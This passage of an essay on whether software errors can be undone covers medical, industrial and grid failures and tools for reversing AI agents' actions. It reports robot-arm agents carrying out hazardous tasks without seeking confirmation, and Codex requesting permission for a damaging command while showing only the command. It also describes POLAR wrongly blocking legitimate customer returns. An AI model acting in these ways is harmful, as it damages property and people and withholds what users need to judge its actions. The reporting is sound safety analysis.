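The causes of the first three accidents are unknown. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the failure, and Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely. Investigators traced the other three accidents to two programming faults, one that caused both Tyler accidents and another that caused the 1987 accident in Yakima.

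Some of this harm could be partly repaired. Surgery relieved the pain of the woman injured in Yakima in 1985 but left her with scars, so in software terms it was compensation rather than restoration.

### An edit made within eight seconds

The operator in Tyler had to type "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons. Most treatments used X-rays, so she sometimes typed "x" out of habit and then corrected it. In March and April 1986, this led to an overdose as follows:

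1. She typed "x" and moved on to the bottom of the screen. The program took the prescription to be complete and began to set up the beam for X-rays.
2. Part of the set-up was to adjust several magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to look for changes to the prescription during this time, but it looked only while a certain marker was on. It turned the marker off too early, after the first of several short delays, and so missed any later change.
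3. Within the eight seconds, she moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. A separate part of the program read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. The beam's settings still came from the old entry, and the program never compared the two.

The screen now showed the right prescription, with the messages "verified" and "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the patient received a current meant for X-rays without the target or the filter in its path.

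Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two things happens first. Race conditions are hard to find by testing. An operator who made the same correction slowly would not have triggered the error, and the Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the error, and had to practise before he could type fast enough to do it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day failed until Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

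### A counter that returned to zero

The man injured in Yakima in 1987 was due to receive a total of 0.86 grays. Before the main treatment, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check that the patient was lying in the right place. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position before the beam could come on.

The program checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero. A set-up routine that ran several hundred times before each treatment kept the number above zero by adding 1 on every pass.

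The flaw was that the program stored the number in a single byte, which can hold only the values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brings it back to the start:

…, 253, 254, 255, 0, 1, 2, …

The program therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. The software started its main tasks every tenth of a second. If the set-up routine ran once each time, the check lapsed for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of these lapses, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. The console showed no dose, so he pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again.

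AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed number instead of adding 1, but this trivial change could not help the patient.

### Why the same fault only blew fuses in the Therac-20

The Therac-20, an older machine, shared some of its software with the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, looked for the editing fault in a Therac-20 that the centre used for teaching. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week when a new class arrived, and then not at all for months. New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that some of these corrections set off the same software fault as in Tyler.

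Nobody in Chicago was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored how the electron beam was being spread. If something was wrong, these circuits kept the beam from turning on, regardless of the software's commands. The fault that killed two people in Tyler only blew fuses in Chicago, and those were easy to replace.

The Therac-25 could cut off an excessive beam, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. By then the patient had already received the overdose. AECL later added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse, and a device that measured the turntable's position separately. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

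### Messages and denials

In September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, a consultant had recommended a separate measurement of the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. If AECL had agreed then, the measurement might have prevented the 1987 overdose, which happened because the turntable was in the wrong place.

AECL, the Therac-25's manufacturer, repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers said no. After an accident in Hamilton, AECL changed the switches and claimed that safety had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. The staff in Yakima later said that this claim was one reason they hadn't suspected the machine when a patient developed strange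 burns. When they asked AECL in early 1986, it replied that the Therac-25 couldn't have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

Hager says he got much the same answer in Tyler a month later. AECL's engineers suggested that an electric shock had injured the patient, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second Tyler patient received his fatal dose four days later.

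In Tyler, the machine's messages didn't make it clear to the operator that the patient had been overdosed. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The screen also gave the dose as 6 units of the 202 prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The machine classed the problem as a "treatment pause", so the operator could continue by pressing one key.

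She had good reason to press it. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, up to 40 times on some days at another clinic, and her instructors had told her that its many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. The patient's room had a camera and an intercom, but that day the video screen was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him.

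After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch underneath. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart did not have AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose.

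Each Tyler overdose took less than a second, so nobody could have stopped it by hand, but people had months to prevent the next one.

### Panama's doubled treatment times

Software can also cause an overdose without controlling the machine that delivers it. In 2000 and 2001, 28 patients at Panama's National Oncology Institute received too much radiation from a machine that was working properly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) traced the overdoses to the software that planned the treatments.

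The planning software calculated how long each beam should stay on, using the outlines of the blocks that shielded healthy tissue. It accepted at most four blocks per beam, but one doctor wanted five. From August 2000, the institute's physicists worked around the limit by tracing several blocks as if they were one, with an inner loop and an outer loop. The software gave the right time if they traced the loops in opposite directions, but about twice the right time if they traced both in the same direction. It displayed no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked correct either way.

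Doubling the time doubles the dose, but it more than doubles the damage, because tissue recovers better from small doses than from large ones. Doctors allow for this by working out what total dose, given 2 grays at a time, would do the same damage. For a total of D grays given d grays at a time, the usual formula is

equivalent dose = D × (d + 3) / (2 + 3)

The 3 is the value the IAEA used for late damage to the intestine. Suppose a doctor prescribes 25 treatments of 2 grays, or 50 grays in total. If each treatment lasts twice as long as it should, the patient gets 25 treatments of 4 grays, or 100 grays, and the equivalent dose is 100 × 7/5 = 140 grays, 2.8 times what the doctor intended. Severe complications are common above 65 to 70 grays, and most of the 28 patients received more than that.

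The physicists didn't check the software's answer by hand or test the new method before using it. In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually long bouts of diarrhoea and asked for a review. The physicists reread the charts but assumed the calculated times were right, and didn't find the error until March 2001.

Eight of the patients had died by the end of May, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The IAEA concluded that most of the damage to the survivors' bowels and bladders "cannot be remedied". By September 2005, 23 of the 28 patients had died, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation (Borrás 2006, *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*).

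Anyone could have undone the error before the first treatment by recalculating a number. Unlike the Tyler patients, these patients could still have been spared some of the harm after treatment began, because their radiation came in daily doses over several weeks. One patient had only six of these treatments before moving to another hospital. He received about 20% too much radiation overall, and the IAEA expected no catastrophic complications.

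### Software errors or physical errors?

The Therac-25 and Panama cases can count as either software errors or physical ones. They began with a wrong value in a computer, but they became permanent when radiation destroyed living tissue.

Leveson and Turner think it is misleading to blame the Therac-25 accidents on a software error alone. They argue that safety is a quality of the whole system, not of the software. The Therac-20 supports this, since it had the same editing fault but caused no known injuries. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up on reports and its overconfidence in its risk estimates. The authorities in the Panama case didn't blame a single party either. According to Borrás, the FDA obtained an order to stop the software's maker from producing radiotherapy devices in the United States, while a Panamanian court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison,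 and both physicists appealed.

This objection to blaming the deaths on software alone is reasonable, but it also applies to robots. If a bug makes a robot arm swing into a worker, the accident also depends on a motor, the lack of a fence and whoever decided not to install one.

The cases show that a program's mistakes aren't always easy to undo. The Panama case shows this even for a program that, like the Post Office's Horizon system, only produced numbers for people to act on. But the cases don't show that digital errors are harder to undo than physical ones. Someone who thinks physical errors are harder to undo could cite the Therac-25 as support, because its errors did permanent harm only when the beam hit a person. If the beam had hit a tank of water in a test, the operator could have reset the machine and carried on.

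The opposing side could reply that robots' errors often begin in software too. The Therac-25 was much like a robot, since it sensed the position of its turntable and moved it. So we should ask of any error whether its effects can be undone and whether anything can stop the wrong command before it causes harm, rather than count the Therac-25's victims as evidence for either side.

The cases also can't show how often software faults injure people. At the time, US hospitals didn't have to report such accidents to the manufacturer. A government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals.

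The distinction between hardware and software safeguards has become less clear. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients because the faulty program couldn't switch them off, much as UniSuper's backups survived because a fault at Google couldn't reach them. An interlock controlled by the same program as the beam might fail when that program does, and the safety systems of industrial plants can have the same weakness.

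## What can software errors do in industrial plants and power grids?

The Therac-25's software controlled one turntable and one beam, while the software in a refinery or a power grid may control thousands of valves, pumps and switches, some of them hundreds of kilometres from the operators. The harm from a failure depends largely on what the equipment contains at the time, such as hot oil, pressurised fuel or reacting chemicals.

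### The control loop and the safety system

Most industrial control programs repeat the same loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a chemical reactor. A controller, usually a small computer, compares the reading with a target and works out a command. An actuator carries out the command, for example by opening a cooling valve.

A simple controller might use this rule:

change in valve opening = K × (measured temperature − target temperature)

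Suppose the target is 80°C, the sensor reads 83°C and K is 4 percentage points per degree. The controller then opens the valve by another 12 points. If an engineer had typed 0.4 instead of 4, the valve would open by only 1.2 points, and the reactor might keep heating up.

The loop corrects many errors without anyone's help. If one wrong command closes the valve too far, the temperature rises, and the controller opens the valve again after the next reading. But it can't do this if the sensor is stuck at 80°C or the controller has crashed.

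Operators supervise many control loops at once through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings and passes on their commands. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists "loss of view and loss of control" among the possible results of a disruption. Operators may no longer see what the equipment is doing, or may see it but be unable to change it.

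Hazardous plants therefore have a separate safety system. Perez explains that it consists of sensors, logic and shutdown valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also brings the plant to that state. For example, an electric current may hold a valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the current stops. If the safety system fails too, a mechanical relief valve can still release excess pressure without software.

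### Why a plant can't be restored from a backup

An engineer can reload a controller's program from a backup in minutes, but this doesn't restore the reactor's earlier temperature or pressure. If the reactor has heated from 80°C to 140°C, it will still be at 140°C when the program restarts. The restored controller may even make things worse if it relies on saved values instead of new readings. For example, if the cooling valve was open when the backup was made and has since closed, the controller may still treat it as open.

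Switching everything off isn't always safe either. If someone cuts the power to a chemical plant, the cooling pumps may stop while the reaction continues. The US workplace safety statute allows for this, as Perez describes. Even a court order against an imminent danger must let people stop work "in a safe and orderly manner".

Closing a valve too quickly can also do damage, because a moving liquid has momentum. If the valve stops the liquid at once, the pressure rises by

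Δp = ρcΔv

where ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed at which pressure waves travel along the pipe, and Δv is the change in the liquid's speed. For gasoline moving at 1.5 metres per second in a steel pipe, this is roughly 740 × 1,000 × 1.5, or 1.1 million pascals. That is about 160 pounds per square inch (psi), and the pressure can climb much higher if pumps upstream keep pushing.

A plant may stay dangerous for weeks after it stops. *Management of Change*, a bulletin from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes an accident at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, after a storm cut its power in November 1998. Power returned after two hours, but restoring the steam supply took another ten. By then, tarry oil had begun to solidify in the pipe leading to a partly filled drum, and operators couldn't cool the drum's contents in the usual way, by injecting steam.

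They left the drum to cool overnight. The next day, sensors on its outer surface showed about 230°F (110°C), far below the 800°F of a typical full drum, so the workers opened it. The oil in the middle was still hot enough to release vapour, which caught fire and killed six people. The CSB found that the drum would have needed weeks to cool on its own. A software fault that stopped the steam supply could have left the drum in the same state, though software didn't cause this accident.

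Restarting a plant is dangerous too. The CSB cites an industry body's finding that accidents are five times as frequent during startup as during normal operation. In August 2008 an explosion killed two people at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia as workers restarted a unit after a control system upgrade. They hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment first, and the operators had too little training on the new system. The upgrade helped to cause the accident, whereas office staff who had trouble with an upgrade could go back to the old version.

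### The Bellingham pipeline

On 10 June 1999 a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, after the computers that controlled it stopped responding. No attacker was involved. The timeline below comes from the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

1. At about 3:00 p.m., an employee of the Olympic Pipe Line Company added new records to a database on the computer that was running the pipeline. He normally operated pipelines and had no formal training in administering the system. Error messages began at about 3:10. He checked the records, found nothing wrong and left the control centre.
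2. Meanwhile, a colleague was switching a gasoline delivery from one terminal to another. Pressure began to build, which was normal, and at 3:18 he ordered another pump to start. The computer failed to carry out the command, and he later had to ask an electrician to shut down a different pump by hand.
3. Pressure also rose at a new terminal called Bayview, where a valve closed automatically. Upstream of the valve, the pressure went from 215 to 1,494 psi in about a minute, and at about 3:28 the pipe burst.
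4. The administrator tried to delete the new records from the backup computer, which had copied them automatically, and then switched to it, but it never worked properly. A supervisor later deleted the records from the main computer, which was stable by about 3:48.
5. The operator apparently didn't know about the leak. He reopened the valve at 4:11 and started pumping again five minutes later. Other valves isolated the break at 4:34.

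About 237,000 gallons of gasoline escaped, a third of it after the restart. The gasoline flowed into a creek and caught fire at about 5:00. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and an 18-year-old man drowned after apparently passing out from the fumes. Undoing the change to the database had taken about 40 minutes from the first error message, and the pipe burst about halfway through that time.

The NTSB names four causes besides the computers. A contractor's digging machinery damaged the pipe during building work in 1994, and Olympic didn't supervise the work properly. Olympic later misjudged inspection results that pointed to the damage. It also hadn't tested all of Bayview's safety devices under realistic conditions, or found out why the terminal's valve kept closing.

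That valve had closed 41 times in the previous six months, but the operators could still control the line each time, and the pressure never exceeded 1,339 psi. On 10 June, when the computers failed, it reached about 1,500 psi. The NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have prevented the increase if the computers had kept working. But an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the pressure, so the accident seems to have required both the old damage and the computer failure.

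Nobody found the exact fault. Engineers tried to reproduce the slowdown by repeatedly entering faulty records into the database, but they couldn't. The best evidence that the records caused it is the timing, since the trouble began soon after the administrator added them and ended after the supervisor deleted them. Olympic's backup computer could take over if the first one broke, but it couldn't protect against a bad change to the first one because it copied the change.

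### The alarm program in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy relied on an alarm program to alert its operators when equipment failed or a measurement passed a safe limit. The program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and FirstEnergy had no alarm for that failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, but without alarms the operators thought nothing was wrong and didn't search their screens for problems.

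At 2:41 the computer running the alarm program failed. A backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first computer at 3:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

Starting at 3:05, three of FirstEnergy's major power lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected automatically. Electricity shifted to other lines, which became overloaded. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failures had spread far beyond Ohio.

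Investigators sorted the causes into four groups, and the alarm failure was in only one. FirstEnergy also hadn't studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was and hadn't kept trees away from its lines. The regional organisations that should have helped it lacked up-to-date information. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which sets standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the people and organisations involved.

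That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the alarm program could still have contributed to the blackout without sending a wrong command to any switch. An hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the start of the cascade. With working alarms, the operators might have used that hour to cut off some customers and relieve the remaining lines.

The blackout could be undone, but slowly. A grid has to be reconnected piece by piece, because operators must match supply and demand at every moment and many power stations need outside electricity to start. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Some of the harm was permanent. The public health researchers Anderson and Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout.

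### What deliberate attacks have damaged

Attacks show what commands to machinery can do, but not how often errors cause the same harm, because an attacker chooses a target and looks for the most damaging commands. A software error would have to produce them by accident.

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing how fast they spun. Around that time, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. Outside analysts think Stuxnet was probably responsible for many of these, although the machines also broke down for other reasons. Removing the program from the plant's computers could protect the remaining centrifuges but couldn't repair the broken ones, so Iran had to compensate for the damage by replacing them.

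In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Perez writes that it was meant to reprogram the safety controllers and was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The attack is not known to have injured anyone. But if the attackers had disabled the safety system unnoticed, the plant would have run normally until some other fault made that system necessary. NIST advises plants to leave the physical key on such controllers in the "Run" position except when someone is programming them.

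On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the farms, they damaged the built-in software of controllers at the grid connections. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Some controllers couldn't restart, so technicians had to repair or replace them. At the heating plant, security software stopped an attempt to erase data, and customers didn't lose heat.

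The attack in Poland damaged mostly replaceable equipment. A similar attack that cut off the heat in midwinter might have killed people, even if engineers had restored every computer within a few days.

### Coding agents that control a robot arm

None of those failures involved an AI agent. But general-purpose coding agents can now control machinery without special training for it. An agent looks at camera images, writes a short program that moves a robot arm, runs it and looks again.

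Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested three OpenAI models this way on 36 tasks. In some tasks, a well-meaning user asks for something that is dangerous only because of what is in the room. One user asks the agent to turn on an induction cooker, but the pot on it is empty. Another asks it to switch on a soldering iron that is lying on a wooden desk. The agent should notice the danger, then refuse or ask the user to confirm. These were the results for the benign requests:

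| Model and setting | Runs that ended in an unsafe outcome | Equivalent out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low reasoning effort | 70.59% | 12 |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium | 76.47% | 13 |
| GPT-6-Astra, high | 94.12% | 16 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 82.35% | 14 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 17 |

None of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run. When a run ended safely, the agent had tried the task and failed. GPT-6-Astra therefore scored lower at low effort because it controlled the arm poorly, not because it was cautious. With better control, fewer of its runs would have ended safely.

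The sample is very small. Sun and Zhang don't state how many of the 36 tasks were benign requests, but every percentage is consistent with 17 such tasks, so a single task changes a score by about six points. They also built a hazard into each task, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would do harm in an ordinary kitchen or laboratory.

Most of the tests took place in a simulator. Sun and Zhang also tried five tasks once each on a real arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome, but only two of the five requests were benign. In one, the arm rubbed an exposed computer memory module with a wet tissue. In the other, it poured water over a module. The paper describes that second request inconsistently. In the main text, the user asks the agent to carry a cup of water past the module, but in a caption, the user asks it to pour the water onto the circuit board, in which case the agent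 did what it was told.

"Unsafe" doesn't mean irreversible, either. The owner can replace a ruined memory module, just like the dropped cup. But if the soldering iron started a fire that spread beyond the desk, the owner might lose irreplaceable things.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial control

Governments have begun to advise plant owners on AI. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

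The American Hospital Association summarises the guidance's four principles in AHA (2025). First, owners should understand the particular risks of AI in these systems. Second, they should assess whether they have a good reason to use it, and protect the data involved. Third, they should establish governance and ways of checking that the AI works properly. Fourth, they should build safety and security practices into the system. The association thinks the advice is also useful to hospitals, because they run heating, energy and life-safety equipment.

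CISA and its partners list model drift and the bypassing of safety processes among the risks. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. For example, a model might learn how quickly a reactor cools when its pipes are clean. If deposits then build up in the pipes, the model will overestimate the cooling. Restoring last month's version wouldn't help, because that version is also based on clean pipes.

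NIST's general guide to industrial control recommends that a system be able to move from full automation to a mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. At Bellingham, the electrician could still shut down a pump by hand when the computer couldn't. A company that gives an agent control of its pumps will need to keep people on site who can shut them down by hand.

### An agent with access to the valves

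Suppose a company uses copies of one agent to adjust the cooling at 200 chemical plants, and an update causes every copy to misread Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius. A human operator who made this mistake would probably make it at one plant, but the agents could make it at all 200 on the same afternoon. The physical damage at each plant would be as permanent as if a person had caused it.

When a software agent controls physical equipment, its errors can spread like other software errors and cause permanent damage far beyond the reach of a single robot arm. If a faulty update reached agents that control cooling at 200 plants, engineers could roll back the update, but they couldn't undo an explosion it had caused. Stopping the agents quickly would normally limit the spread, but in this case it could leave the plants with nothing controlling their cooling.

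Physical limits still reduce the damage an agent can do. A valve can't open further than its design allows, and a relief valve will release pressure whatever the agent commands. The plants may also differ enough that the same mistake is harmless at most of them. The worst outcome becomes much more likely if the agent can change the safety system's limits as well as the cooling.

Taking away the agent's access to the valves would remove much of this risk, but not all of it. An agent that only summarised alarms might still leave out an important one, leaving the operators in much the same position as FirstEnergy's were in 2003.

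## Can software be built so that its errors can be undone?

Taking away an agent's access prevents some errors, but it also prevents useful work. Developers can instead give the agent tools whose effects people can reverse. That possibility is the best reply to the claim that software agents' errors can be harder to undo than robots' errors. An email program sends messages at once because developers wrote it that way, and they could make it save drafts instead, but they can't change the physics that breaks a dropped cup.

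miclchen proposes a layer of software between the agent and every service it uses. The layer would let harmless actions through, such as looking up a calendar. It would save emails as drafts and meetings as tentative until a person had reviewed them. Purchases, and deletions with no earlier version to go back to, would each need explicit approval. In one example, a recruiting agent works for an hour and leaves 17 actions waiting: eight draft replies, three interviews, five changes to candidates' records and a message to the hiring manager. miclchen thinks a person could skim them all in three to five minutes.

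### What each remedy covers

Most of the techniques are older than software agents, and each works for only some kinds of effect:

| Remedy | How it works | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | The system keeps changes apart from the real data until someone accepts them | Edits and deletions in files and databases | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Delayed sending | The system holds a message for a set time | Messages that someone stops in time | Errors nobody notices before the time is up |
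| Recoverable deletion | The system moves data to a bin | Deletions | Data lost once the bin is emptied |
| Backups the agent can't reach | A separate login or company protects the copies | Deleted or damaged data | Work done since the last copy |
| Compensating actions | A refund, cancellation or correction follows the mistake | Payments, bookings and false statements | Fees, delays and what others did meanwhile |
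| Human approval | A person must agree before the action happens | Disclosures and anything else with no undo | Errors the person approves |

### Staging an agent's changes to files

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, also built a remedy called YoloFS. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. It works in three steps:

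1. The agent sees what looks like the user's ordinary disk, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

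YoloFS monitors files rather than commands, so it also covers changes made by shell commands, which the undo functions in coding agents often miss. Reading a password cannot be undone, so if a command tries to open a file in a sensitive place, YoloFS can pause the command and ask the user first.

To test YoloFS, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs that did hidden damage. In one, a command that was supposed to check code for mistakes deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

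In the remaining three, Claude Code accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. YoloFS still held these changes for review, so a user could have rejected them. But these tests used an automated script in place of a user, so they don't show whether a person would have noticed the damage. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code each, and the list of changes to review in a real project could be very long.

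On 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It also asked the user fewer questions with YoloFS, an average of 0.4 per task instead of 0.9. OpenAI's Codex did at least as well without YoloFS, succeeding on every task and also averaging 0.4 questions, because it tries commands in a sandbox first. But when a command that would do hidden damage failed in the sandbox, Codex asked for permission to run it outside and showed the user only the command, not what it would do.

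### Rolling back a failed repair

Rollback is harder in a system that customers are using. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. STRATUS takes only actions that it has a way to undo, and it replaces some destructive actions with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by scoring the state of the service before and after:

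severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. A repair can take up to 20 commands, and the severity may rise along the way. If the severity ends no higher than it began, STRATUS keeps the repair; otherwise, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. In one of the paper's examples, the severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the commands and the severity returns to 15.

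STRATUS, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, fixed 9 of 13 faults in a simulated cloud when it could undo failed attempts before trying again. It fixed three when it retried without undoing them, and two when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a failed repair often leaves the service in a worse state for the next attempt. Undo can therefore help an agent finish its work as well as limit the damage.

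Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never ends above its starting level, but the proof assumes that every undo works exactly. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a repair involves outside systems. The severity score also leaves out some harms. If a repair exposed a customer database without setting off an alert, the severity wouldn't rise and STRATUS would keep the repair. An undo also doesn't recover orders that customers couldn't place in the meantime.

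### Holding back what can't be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles each action according to its type. The system carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but it holds emails and money transfers until the whole task is ready to commit. If one booking for a trip fails, for example, Atomix cancels the others, as a saga would, and discards the unsent confirmation email.

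The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, because the task behind each one had failed or had been called off:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the wrong label on the email tool | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero but required more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels, which developers have to get right for every tool.

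Atomix stood out less in a test of ordinary failures. When each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and agents restarting from a checkpoint completed 16. Agents using the other methods completed at most two.

Atomix would still send the law firm's file to the wrong client if every step ran smoothly, because nothing would signal that the task should be abandoned. It also can't release two held actions as a single unit, so if it makes a payment and the email server then fails, the task is left half done. Only the bank and the email company could prevent this, by agreeing to commit both actions together.

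Whether an agent can safely retry an action also depends on outside services. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether, for example, a payment went through. Two small models completed 84% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again repeated an action, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

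Gray's old remedy of numbering every instruction prevented all duplicates in subscription renewals and wire transfers, because the server checked the number and ignored repeats. In five of the 12 tasks, the server didn't check the number, and every trial produced a duplicate. Irreversibility may therefore be a design choice, but often the company that runs the service makes that choice, rather than the agent's owner.

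### Refusing actions that have no inverse

A stricter system could refuse any action that nobody knows how to undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried this with a program that looks for an inverse before it lets an agent change anything:

1. A developer writes a catalogue of which tools undo which others, under what conditions and at what cost.
2. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches the catalogue and the current records for steps that would reverse it.
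3. POLAR gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0.
4. The lowest score counts for the whole sequence. If it is below 0.8, or if a step has no known inverse, POLAR refuses.

For instance, if three steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81 and POLAR allows it. Adding an email to an outsider would lower the score to 0. POLAR doesn't test the inverse, so its approval doesn't prove that the undo would work.

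The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest got worse. At the shop, five of the six models got worse. POLAR often blocked the return of delivered goods there, though customers can have good reasons to return them.

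In another airline test, a version of POLAR that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full version, so the search for an inverse may have added little. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. POLAR can't distinguish a mistake from an irreversible action that the customer wants.

### What review and rollback miss

Staging postpones the point at which an agent's actions become final but doesn't remove it. Once a user commits an agent's changes, any mistake among them is in the real files, and the user has to look for a backup. An approved email, once sent, is as hard to recall as it would be without staging.

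Disclosure cannot be undone, as miclchen accepts. Layers like this one would normally let an agent search the web without review, since a search changes nothing, but the search terms can reveal what a company is working on. An agent could also give away a secret in a meeting's title, even if a reviewer approves the meeting.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work, as the recovery tests on shared files showed. The problem grows when several agents work at once. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's. Researchers have worked on coordinated rollback for databases and cloud applications, but the paper finds no solution for a single agent that edits files, a database and a web service in one task.

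Human approval is supposed to catch the rest, but people stop reading approval requests when there are too many. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some did so because a single session could produce hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

Reviewing actions in batches reduces interruptions, but miclchen estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes, or 6 to 15 seconds each. That is long enough to spot a strange subject line, but probably not to check that an attachment belongs to the right client.

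It may seem that several imperfect safeguards together would be enough. If reviewers catch a share p of bad actions, and people can undo a share r of all actions, a simple estimate of the bad actions that do permanent harm is

(1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 90% and r = 80%, the formula gives 2%. This holds only if irreversible errors are as easy to spot as the others. If reviewers catch only half of the irreversible ones, the result is 10%. miclchen warns that this is likely for leaks, which can be hard to notice and impossible to reverse.

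### What robots can do instead

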